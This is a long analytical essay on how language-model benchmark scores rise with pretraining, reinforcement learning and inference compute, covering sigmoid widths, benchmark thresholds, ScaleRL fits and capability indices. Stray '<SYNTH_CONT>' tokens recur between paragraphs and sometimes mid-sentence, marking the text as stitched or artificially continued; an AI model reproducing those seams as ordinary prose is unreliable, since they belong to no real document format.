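Wu and Lo think hard questions often contain a distraction that models must learn to ignore. For example, one MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct option. For the easy questions, they suggest double descent as an explanation, in which medium-sized models overfit their training data and larger ones perform better.

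The thresholds were about 3 × 10²² FLOP for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2 × 10²³ for questions in Persian. On a measure similar to the Brier score, scores on the Persian questions rose smoothly, but those on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. This is further evidence that the choice of measure explains only some of the jumps.

Wu and Lo also used the pattern for forecasting. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU, this predicted the rise, while an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models did not. However, they used information that a forecaster working before the rise would not have had. They chose the thresholds by hand from charts that included the later models, and picked the curve shapes to match the patterns they had seen.

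The pattern also depends on how performance is measured. Wu and Lo scored each model by the probability it gave the correct option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1. Without this rescaling, scores on arithmetic and the Persian questions never got worse. When they used accuracy instead, scores on the hard questions dropped at first and then stayed near zero, with no clear recovery. The opposing trends also didn't appear on HellaSwag or ARC, where accuracy improves steadily. They may explain some plateaus, but scores can start out flat without them.

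### Digits and letters hidden in tokens

Scores on arithmetic and word unscrambling may rise suddenly partly because a language model's tokens often contain several digits or letters. If a tokeniser splits 1234 into 12 and 34 but 1235 into 1 and 235, the two numbers share no tokens even though they differ by one. The model has to learn which digits each token contains before it can add numbers digit by digit, and how tokens are spelled before it can unscramble words.

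Under this explanation, scores stay low while the model learns which digits or letters each token contains, then rise quickly because the rest of the task is fairly simple. If so, a model that reads one character at a time should need less compute to succeed and should improve more smoothly.

PaLM splits numbers into separate digits, which Wei and colleagues list among the possible reasons it outperformed older models of similar compute. PaLM also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation. Tokenisation is also unlikely to explain sudden rises on proverbs or metaphors, which don't depend on individual letters. For arithmetic and spelling, though, a measured width may reflect the tokeniser as much as the difficulty of the task.

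### Jumps that differ between training runs

Researchers still disagree about whether emergent abilities appear suddenly (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Some recent work studies changes inside a model during training rather than its benchmark scores.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden gains to attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. It found that capabilities appear abruptly and at random points as models learn these patterns, while the overall loss falls smoothly. The researchers could bring out a capability before it appeared naturally by intervening on a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier words to use. Larger models learned the patterns sooner on average.

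These findings support Michaud and colleagues' quantization model, in which many sudden gains add up to a smooth fall in overall loss. They also mean that a task can have one width in a single training run and another in the average over many runs. Suppose every run jumps from 0% to 100% on a task, but the compute at which it jumps varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs. Each run then has a width of zero, while the average over many runs has a width of about 1.3 OOMs. A developer who can afford only one large run will see the jump but can't predict where in that range it will come.

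### How wide the rise on a single task is

For a narrow task such as multiplication or word unscrambling, a reasonable range for the rise from a low to a near-perfect score is about 1 to 3 OOMs of training compute, with 2 as a central estimate. This range is based mainly on the four narrow tasks in Ruan and colleagues' comparison. Tasks that combine several skills can need more compute. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rise spanned 2.2 to 4.0 OOMs, depending on the prompt and the study.

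Benchmark averages give some support to the upper end of the range. BIG-Bench Hard had a width of 2.7 OOMs when models reasoned step by step and 3.5 OOMs when they did not. Averaging across tasks widens the curve, so the typical task in the benchmark should be no wider than the benchmark itself, although individual tasks could be. This assumes that models eventually reach a near-perfect score on all the tasks and that the conversion to Llama-2 compute is accurate.

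The lower end is much less certain, because few model families have enough sizes to distinguish a rise over one order of magnitude of compute from an instant jump. Researchers have also paid most attention to tasks with striking jumps. Scores on the 58 BIG-Bench tasks that improved smoothly probably rose over a wider range of compute, but Wei and colleagues did not publish those ranges.

Knowing the typical width also doesn't make a particular task easy to forecast. Epoch AI's predictions for individual BIG-Bench tasks one OOM ahead were off by 18 percentage points on average. Near the midpoint of a curve 2 OOMs wide, that is equivalent to an error of about a third of an OOM of compute, and the error is larger where the curve is flatter. Measuring width better would require one model family with closely spaced sizes throughout the rise, several training runs at each size, and enough questions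 to distinguish a 1% success rate from zero.

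## Reinforcement learning compute and the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Almost all the widths so far are in pretraining compute, the compute used in the main training run, where a model learns to predict text. For models released since late 2024, benchmark scores also depend heavily on reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is adjusted to make its successful attempts more likely. Inference compute is the computation the model uses for each answer, which grows with the amount of reasoning it writes out first. Models trained to reason at length before answering are called reasoning models, and the first were OpenAI's o1 series, released in September 2024.

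Leaving reinforcement learning compute off the horizontal axis caused little error at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but also reports that it grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, doesn't cover it, because most of the work is writing attempts. In the paper's typical setup, 64 of the 80 processors wrote attempts and 16 updated the model.

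### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues measured how a model's pass rate (the share of attempts that are correct) rises with reinforcement learning compute C, while the pretrained model and the training problems stay the same. They fitted this formula:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training, and R₀ is the pass rate before training. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and the exponent B sets how steep the rise is.

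The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Most of them used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 maths problems whose answers software can check. The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

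They first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting a curve to the first half of each run and using it to predict the second half. In the largest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also stayed accurate up to 45,000. These extrapolations are short, at 0.3 and 0.45 OOMs, while Bhagia and colleagues had to extrapolate 2.3 OOMs beyond the largest run in their ladder of small models.

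The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law to the largest run, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the prediction fell to 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the run leveled off near 65%.

The score at which reinforcement learning levels off also depends on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised this ceiling from 52% to 61%, while several other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. A method that looks better early in training can therefore end up worse.

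### From the exponent to a width

If g is the share of the total gain that the model has made, the formula becomes g = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B). On a log scale of compute, this is the logistic curve again, with k = 2.3 × B. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 4.39 ÷ k orders of magnitude of compute, or 1.91 ÷ B.

Khatri and colleagues published constants for ten curves from their larger runs, seven of which are below. The widths are arithmetic on those constants.

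| Run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Width in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 1.0 |
| 8 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 58.5% | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.8 |
| Longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 1.0 |
| Larger batches (the 100,000-hour run) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 1.2 |
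| Maths and code together, maths score | 59.5% | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.9 |
| Maths and code together, code score | 61.5% | 1,675 | 1.09 | 1.8 |

These widths are much smaller than most of those for pretraining, but they measure a different rise. Each curve starts at the score of a pretrained model, which has already learned most of the mathematics it needs, and ends at the ceiling of that run. If the model in the 100,000-hour run started at a pass rate of 30%, the points at 10% and 90% of its gain would be pass rates of about 33% and 61%, so the 1.1 OOMs would cover a rise of only 28 points. More compute on the same recipe would never bring this model to a near-perfect score, because its ceiling is 64.5%.

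Raising the score further requires a better training recipe or a better pretrained model. Llama 4 Scout can reach a higher maximum score than the 8-billion-parameter model, and it overtook that model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A full account of how scores rise from low to near-perfect would therefore need to show pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute on separate axes.

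Unusually, the measurements of the 100,000-hour run cover the whole rise. By the fitted formula, the model had made 10% of its gain at about 3,000 GPU-hours and 90% at about 40,000. Fits to different stretches of the run put B between 1.56 and 1.70, so the width is 1.1 to 1.2 OOMs. In the standard run, the formula puts the 10% point at about 800 GPU-hours, but this is extrapolated backwards, because Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits. In that early phase, the pass rate usually rose fast and almost in a straight line, without the slow start of a sigmoid.

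Shorter runs can't establish a width. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) considered the same formula, but its runs stopped too early to determine the ceiling, so it fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid and a straight line both fitted the measured range well. A straight line has no ceiling, so it has no point at which 90% of the gain is complete.

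Khatri and colleagues drew their test problems from the same collection as their training problems, so the widths apply to problems that closely resemble the training material. Scores on a separate maths competition rose along with the test scores.

### OpenAI's charts

There are only a few published charts for frontier models. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the two that OpenAI released with o1, which both show scores on AIME, a maths competition for school students. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute.

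Ord concluded that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 2 OOMs more inference compute but about 4 OOMs more reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart, which combines the training of o1 and o3 on another version of AIME, fits the reinforcement learning estimate fairly well. If all three curves are logistic and run from 0 to 100%, the reported scores determine their full widths.

| Curve | Reported rise | Width, 10% to 90% |
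|---|---|---|
| o1, reinforcement learning compute | 33% to 66% over 2 OOMs | 6.4 OOMs |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning compute | 26% to 88% over 4 OOMs | 5.8 OOMs |
| o1, inference compute | 20% to 80% over 2 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs |

Most of the difference from Khatri and colleagues' 1 OOM comes from the choice of endpoints. The two results are much closer when measured in points per OOM. OpenAI's models gained about 16 points per OOM of reinforcement learning, and the 100,000-hour run, with the invented starting score of 30%, gained about 25 points per OOM over the middle of its rise.

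Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that inference is often the cheaper way to raise a score, but advises taking the factor of 10,000 "with a grain of salt". The slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and better algorithms can change them. ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of training costs.

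The missing numbers are the weaker objection, because Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of the essay, reproduces a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms that each covers 2 orders of magnitude. The slope is therefore probably about right for OpenAI's methods of 2024 and early 2025. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, and it covers only one kind of mathematics.

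Ord also tried to convert reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute. In two earlier estimates, one of them from programs that play board games, 100 times the training compute was worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many OOMs as inference for the same gain, 1 OOM of pretraining would be worth about 3 OOMs of reinforcement learning. The 6 OOMs in the table would then correspond to about 2 OOMs of pretraining, which matches the central estimate for a single narrow task. This agreement is weak evidence because it depends on two rough conversions.

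### The same gain on an axis of total compute

If we plot scores against the sum of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute, the width depends on how large reinforcement learning was to begin with. Each row below shows a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, with pretraining unchanged.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute | OOMs of total compute |
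|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | 0.04 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | 0.26 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times | 0.74 |

If every tenfold increase adds 16 points, the first row looks like an almost vertical jump on a chart of total compute, and the last row looks like an ordinary slope. Ord uses the figures in the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. The last row is roughly where xAI would start after Grok 4, since a chart from its launch suggested that the two kinds of compute had become about equal.

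Ord estimated that developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold by late 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. He thought they might still be able to afford another factor of 10 or 100, but that cheap gains would end there. A very steep rise in benchmark scores between 2024 and 2026 may therefore come from this one-time opportunity to add compute cheaply. If so, it would be a poor guide to how much more compute later rises will take.

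### Two benchmarks that saturated in 14 months

Scores on two hard benchmarks rose from near zero to near perfect in 2025 and 2026. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems in September 2026.

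Each rise took 14 months. To compare them with the other widths, we have to convert calendar time into effective compute, which takes two growth rates:

- Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year (0.7 OOMs) since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times.
- Better algorithms multiply effective compute by perhaps 3 to 6 times a year (0.5 to 0.8 OOMs). The upper figure is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The lower one is roughly what an earlier analysis led by Ho found for 2012 to 2023.

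Together these give 1.2 to 1.5 OOMs a year, and over 14 months

(0.70 + 0.48) × 14/12 ≈ 1.4 OOMs, or (0.70 + 0.78) × 14/12 ≈ 1.7 OOMs

The rises on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 both cover more than the range from 10% to 90%. If scores follow a logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% would take 73% of the OOMs in the ARC-AGI-2 rise and 66% of those in the FrontierMath Tier 4 rise, so the widths are about 0.9 to 1.3 OOMs. The width was 2.7 OOMs for BIG-Bench Hard with step-by-step reasoning and about 5.6 OOMs for MMLU-Pro.

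This calculation uses average trends, and nobody has measured the training compute before and after these rises. The two benchmarks are also a biased sample because they saturated unusually fast.

### How far the conversion can be trusted

The compute term is a guess for the leading closed models of 2026. The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Later models have probably used more. If they had not, only the algorithmic term would remain, and the gain over 14 months would be 0.6 to 0.9 OOMs.

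The algorithmic term is even less certain. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Combining that range with the interval for training compute gives a result between 0.7 and 2.9 OOMs.

Progress may also have sped up during the 14 months. METR, an organisation that independently assesses AI systems, investigated research at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the whole frontier sped up by that much, and if these scores rise linearly with OOMs of effective compute, the rise on ARC-AGI-2 would span 2.2 to 2.7 OOMs instead of 1.4 to 1.7.

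Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check METR's estimate in detail. There is also no sign of the same acceleration across the industry. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so a rate of algorithmic progress estimated from older models probably leaves out much of what reasoning added.

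Scores can also rise quickly when developers train for a particular benchmark. They can write or generate large numbers of similar problems and use them for reinforcement learning, and Khatri and colleagues' runs show how far about 1 OOM of such training can take a model towards its ceiling. A general rate of algorithmic progress doesn't account for this. If developers prepared for these two benchmarks, effective compute for them grew faster than effective compute in general, so the widths above are too small.

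Changes to the tests seem to matter less here. An audit corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*), so the first and last scores come from different versions. In the worst case, the errors made it impossible for a model to get credit for 42% of the original Tier 4 problems. The highest possible score would then have been 58%, and the early 5% would be a normalised score of about 9%. That would raise the estimated width by less than a tenth. Differences in the software around the model could change the estimate more, as the two setups for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified showed.

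Later models may also have spent more computation on each answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. At the rate shown in OpenAI's inference chart, a tenfold increase in computation per answer would account for a little under a quarter of the log-odds rise on ARC-AGI-2.

But newer models can reach a similar score with fewer tokens. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for a similar score in December. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models also use more computation because they now complete larger tasks, which would take a person longer too. To separate the effect of training from that of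 longer answers, a tester would have to run the 2025 and 2026 models on the same problems, with the same software and the same budget per answer.

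## How far apart the thresholds of different benchmarks lie

How much more compute the next benchmark will take depends on the spread between the benchmarks' thresholds, which a developer can't infer from the width of one benchmark's curve. The spread varies a lot with the score and the benchmarks a researcher chooses to compare.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2023) collects three posts in which he projects how scores on the benchmarks in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper would rise with more compute. The 2020 post of the same name covers eight sizes of GPT-3 and 11 categories of task, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

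Finnveden plotted each category's normalised score against the logarithm of the models' loss on general text, then used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to work out how much compute it would take to lower the loss further. Plotting scores against model size would have been misleading, because OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed according to the scaling laws of the time. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a line through all eight would have been too shallow.

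Both steps involved guesswork. He put the ceiling about 5% above human performance where OpenAI had reported it. For translation, he chose 55 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

Converting loss to compute was harder. Kaplan and colleagues had a formula for the lowest loss at a given amount of compute, but above about a trillion parameters, that compute is too little for even one pass through the text the model would need. Finnveden instead used their formula for loss as a function of parameters and amount of text, and assumed a single pass. Another set of constants from the same paper would have raised his compute estimates by a factor of 2 to 5.

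He fitted straight lines and sigmoids to the scores. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90%, because progress should slow near the top. The sigmoids seemed more likely to be too pessimistic, because most scores had so far risen almost in a straight line. He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and that 5 to 6 would more likely than not be enough.

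Most categories improved at similar rates and started and ended at similar scores, which suggests that their thresholds lie close together. But Finnveden pointed out that this was partly due to selection, since the tasks were all suitably difficult for the language models of the time. A benchmark that every GPT-3 model failed completely, or that they all solved, would have been little use in the paper.

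Three categories didn't fit the pattern. Scores on arithmetic and word unscrambling stayed flat and then rose fast, so he fitted sigmoids to them but not straight lines. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, only the largest model had begun to improve. People wrote the ANLI questions over three rounds to fool a language model, which researchers retrained on the earlier questions before each new round. He left ANLI out of both kinds of extrapolation because the scores had barely risen. This was reasonable, but it removed the benchmark that probably had the highest threshold.

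### Checks against later models

*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) compared the sigmoids with the results of Google's PaLM. Google hadn't published a comparable loss, so Finnveden estimated one from the model's size and training data. In 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4.

| Model | Above the trend | On the trend | Below the trend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE (a set of language tests) | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | Completing passages, pronouns, question answering | On the trend |
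| GPT-4 | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande, DROP (reading and arithmetic) | On the trend |

PaLM also improved a lot on ANLI, as one would expect if it had reached the steep part of the curve.

The 2023 update replaced Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws with the Chinchilla formula. Developers who follow the Chinchilla formula reach a given loss with less compute, so this change alone lowered the estimated compute needed for near-perfect scores. PaLM-2's training compute was uncertain because its size and training data were known only from a leak. Finnveden considered anything from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP plausible, and the model's average score matched the trend at a value within that range.

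For GPT-4, he used an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his earlier charts, and models had nearly saturated those four. He also found an average exactly on the trend slightly disappointing, because GPT-4 should have benefited from better algorithms and fine-tuning that the GPT-3 models lacked. He had made the same point about PaLM.

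These checks are better evidence about the average than about the spread. When GPT-4 does better than expected on ARC-Challenge and worse on WinoGrande, the errors cancel in the average, but the estimated distance between the two benchmarks' thresholds is off by the sum of both errors. The checks also cover only small increases in compute. By the usual estimates, PaLM took 0.9 OOMs more training compute than GPT-3, and GPT-4 took 1.8 OOMs more than GPT-3.

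Finnveden judged in 2023, from the curves fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM, that an average score of 90% was about 1 OOM away and 95% about 3 OOMs away. If the average followed a single logistic curve, a gap of 2 OOMs between 90% and 95% would imply a width of almost 12 OOMs. More likely, most categories would be close to a perfect score by then, and a few slow ones would hold the average down.

### Crossings and midpoints

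It's tempting to measure the spread by reading off where each curve crosses 90%. But this mixes the position of a curve with its width. For two logistic curves,

distance between 90% crossings = distance between midpoints + ½ × (difference in widths)

Suppose two benchmarks have the same midpoint, but going from 10% to 90% takes 2 OOMs of compute on one and 6 on the other. The narrow one crosses 90% 1 OOM past the midpoint and the wide one 3 OOMs past it, so the crossings are 2 OOMs apart. At 10%, the wide benchmark crosses 2 OOMs earlier than the narrow one. Thresholds near the bottom of the curve, such as the compute used by Wei and colleagues' first models above chance, can therefore put benchmarks in a different order from thresholds near the top.

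The effect is large on real benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested one model family on eight benchmarks that are also in the GPT-3 paper. The table gives estimates of each benchmark's midpoint and 90% crossing relative to HellaSwag, based on the width and the score that the larger models reached. The experiment's curves are not symmetrical, so the 90% crossing comes 61% of a width after the midpoint instead of half a width.

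| Benchmark | Width in OOMs | Midpoint, compared with HellaSwag | 90% crossing, compared with HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 7.8 | 1.0 earlier | 0.8 later |
| ARC-Easy | 7.1 | 0.3 earlier | 1.1 later |
| HellaSwag | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| PIQA | 10.4 | 0.2 later | 3.6 later |
| WinoGrande | 6.0 | 1.5 later | 2.2 later |
| TriviaQA | 6.5 | 1.7 later | 2.7 later |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.2 | 2.0 later | 3.4 later |
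| WebQS | 11.6 | 4.1 later | 8.2 later |

HellaSwag and PIQA have almost the same midpoint, but their 90% crossings are 3.6 orders of magnitude apart. LAMBADA reaches its midpoint with less compute than HellaSwag but needs more to reach 90%. Across all eight benchmarks, the midpoints span 5.1 orders of magnitude and the 90% crossings span 8.2. Without WebQS, the midpoints span 3.0 and the crossings 3.6.

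The midpoints are accurate to a few tenths of an OOM at best. The crossings are much less certain, because most lie far beyond the largest model in the experiment. This usually makes midpoints the better measure of spread, though a developer who needs a reliable system may care more about the crossings.

### A difficulty for every benchmark

Finnveden's method requires scores from models whose loss is known or easy to estimate, on benchmarks that all of them attempted. Ho and colleagues avoid both requirements. They fit a sigmoid to benchmark scores alone to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. If two benchmarks have no models in common, a third benchmark that shares models with each can link them. This let the researchers put LAMBADA, from 2016, on the same scale as the FrontierMath problems of 2025.

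Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0. They also set its slope to 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, has 2.65. Ho and colleagues show most of the difficulties only on a chart, but they report that the hardest benchmarks were still well above the best models' capability. The difficulties therefore range over at least 2.65 units, the distance from WinoGrande to GPT-5.

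The top of that range is probably too high. Few models had done well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data for them came from the flat start of the curve, where it is hard to tell a benchmark that models are about to solve from one that is far out of reach. Ho and colleagues warn that this makes the newest benchmarks seem harder than they are.

Epoch AI keeps an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, have equal midpoints but unequal widths. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

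| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for a score of 10% | 118 | 135 |
| Capability for a score of 50% | 145 | 145 |
| Capability for a score of 90% | 173 | 156 |
| Width, 10% to 90% | 55 points | 21 points |

The 90% crossings are 17 points apart, more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. WeirdML's curve is probably wider because its questions vary more in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on what benchmarks measure, also describes this effect.

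### From difficulty to compute

Ho and colleagues don't use compute when they fit the scale, so converting a difference in difficulty to OOMs takes another step. For models that share a training recipe, capability (C) follows a straight line:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, not the steepness of a benchmark's curve. One OOM is 2.30 units of natural logarithm, so capability rises by 2.30 × k per OOM. The average k for three generations of Llama models is 0.168, which gives 0.39 units of capability per OOM. At that rate, the 2.65 units between WinoGrande and GPT-5's level correspond to about 6.9 OOMs.

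That figure needs a correction for guessing, because WinoGrande questions have only two options and the formula, which runs from 0 to 1, makes no allowance for chance. If Ho and colleagues fitted raw accuracies, a model whose capability equals WinoGrande's difficulty of 0 is still guessing. Halfway between chance and a perfect score is a raw accuracy of 75%, which a curve with a slope of 1 reaches at a capability of 1.10. This corrected midpoint is 1.55 units below GPT-5's level, or about 4.0 OOMs. The hard end of the range needs little correction, because a lucky guess is very unlikely on problems like those in FrontierMath.

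| Source of k | k | Units per OOM | Spread, uncorrected | Spread, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 6.4 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 5.8 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 9.6 OOMs | 5.6 OOMs |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.39 | 6.9 OOMs | 4.0 OOMs |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.51 | 5.2 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs |

The last row pools models trained with different recipes, so better algorithms make k too high and the spread too low. Among the model families, LLaMA 3.1 is the outlier. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that row but had no strong reason to leave it out.

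The average rate has some support. With the same correction for guessing, it gives WinoGrande a width of about 7 OOMs, and the experiment at Apple gave 6. The main weakness is extrapolation. The LLaMA 2 models, for example, cover only about one OOM of compute, and the conversion assumes that the same straight line continues for four or more. The models at the top of the scale also owe much of their capability to reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The conversion expresses their advantage as an equivalent amount of Llama-style training, but nobody knows whether such training alone could get a model that far.

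ECI points can be roughly converted to OOMs in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.68 to 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so one OOM corresponds to 9 to 11 ECI points. By this conversion, WeirdML is about 5 to 6 OOMs wide and ARC-AGI about 2, and their 90% crossings are 1.5 to 1.8 OOMs apart.

### When one scale isn't enough

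Giving each benchmark a single difficulty makes sense only if the same benchmarks are hard for different models, and to a large extent they are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. These correlations don't show how far apart the benchmarks lie, however, because two benchmarks can rank every model identically and still have midpoints 5 OOMs apart.

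The compute distance between two benchmarks' thresholds depends on the developer when developers' models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than their overall capability would predict on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognizing places from images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The distance between these two benchmarks is therefore likely to differ between Anthropic's and Google's training recipes.

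*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people score almost perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single capability scale can't produce both orders of difficulty, so the lab used four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with many actions, and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

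However, the data are barely enough to support the four-skill version. Models and people had attempted only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark. Repeated fits produced different sets of four skills until the lab added assumptions, for example that newer models in a series are usually better than older ones. If the four-skill version is right, the compute separating two benchmarks that draw on different skills isn't fixed. A developer who shifts training towards long tasks could reduce the compute needed to reach one benchmark but not another.

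The four-skill model has no score ceiling below 100%, which can also distort its difficulty estimates. The lab suggests adding one so that a saturated benchmark doesn't get an extremely high difficulty estimate.

### The choice of benchmarks

The midpoints of the GPT-3 benchmarks in the Apple experiment span about 3 OOMs without WebQS, or 5 with it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the spread is at least 4 OOMs after correcting for guessing, if the hardest benchmarks are really above GPT-5's level. These figures are closer than one might expect from such different methods, but both measure the distance between the easiest and hardest benchmarks in a collection, so they depend heavily on which benchmarks are included.

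The distance between the lowest and highest midpoints also depends on the number of benchmarks. If midpoints follow a normal distribution, the expected distance is 2.7 standard deviations for 7 benchmarks and 4.3 for 38. Adding 31 benchmarks of the same kind to a collection of 7 that spans 3.0 OOMs would therefore be expected to widen the span to about 4.7 OOMs. That alone could account for the difference between the two estimates. Comparing the standard deviations of the midpoints would be fairer, because the standard deviation doesn't grow this way as benchmarks are added.

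The distance between thresholds also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. OpenAI chose tasks that suited the models of 2020, which kept the midpoints in Finnveden's charts close together, and leaving out ANLI kept the extrapolated crossings even closer. Epoch AI's selection spreads the thresholds further apart. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that models haven't yet saturated, and it added older ones to cover a wider range of difficulty because that makes the capability estimates more precise.

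When Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of their benchmarks, the estimated growth in frontier capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials, compared with 0.55 for the full set, so the scale is fairly stable. But the distance between the easiest and hardest benchmarks on it changes whenever someone publishes a harder benchmark or Epoch AI retires an easy one, even if the models stay the same.

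## Whether benchmark thresholds can stand in for the tasks of the economy

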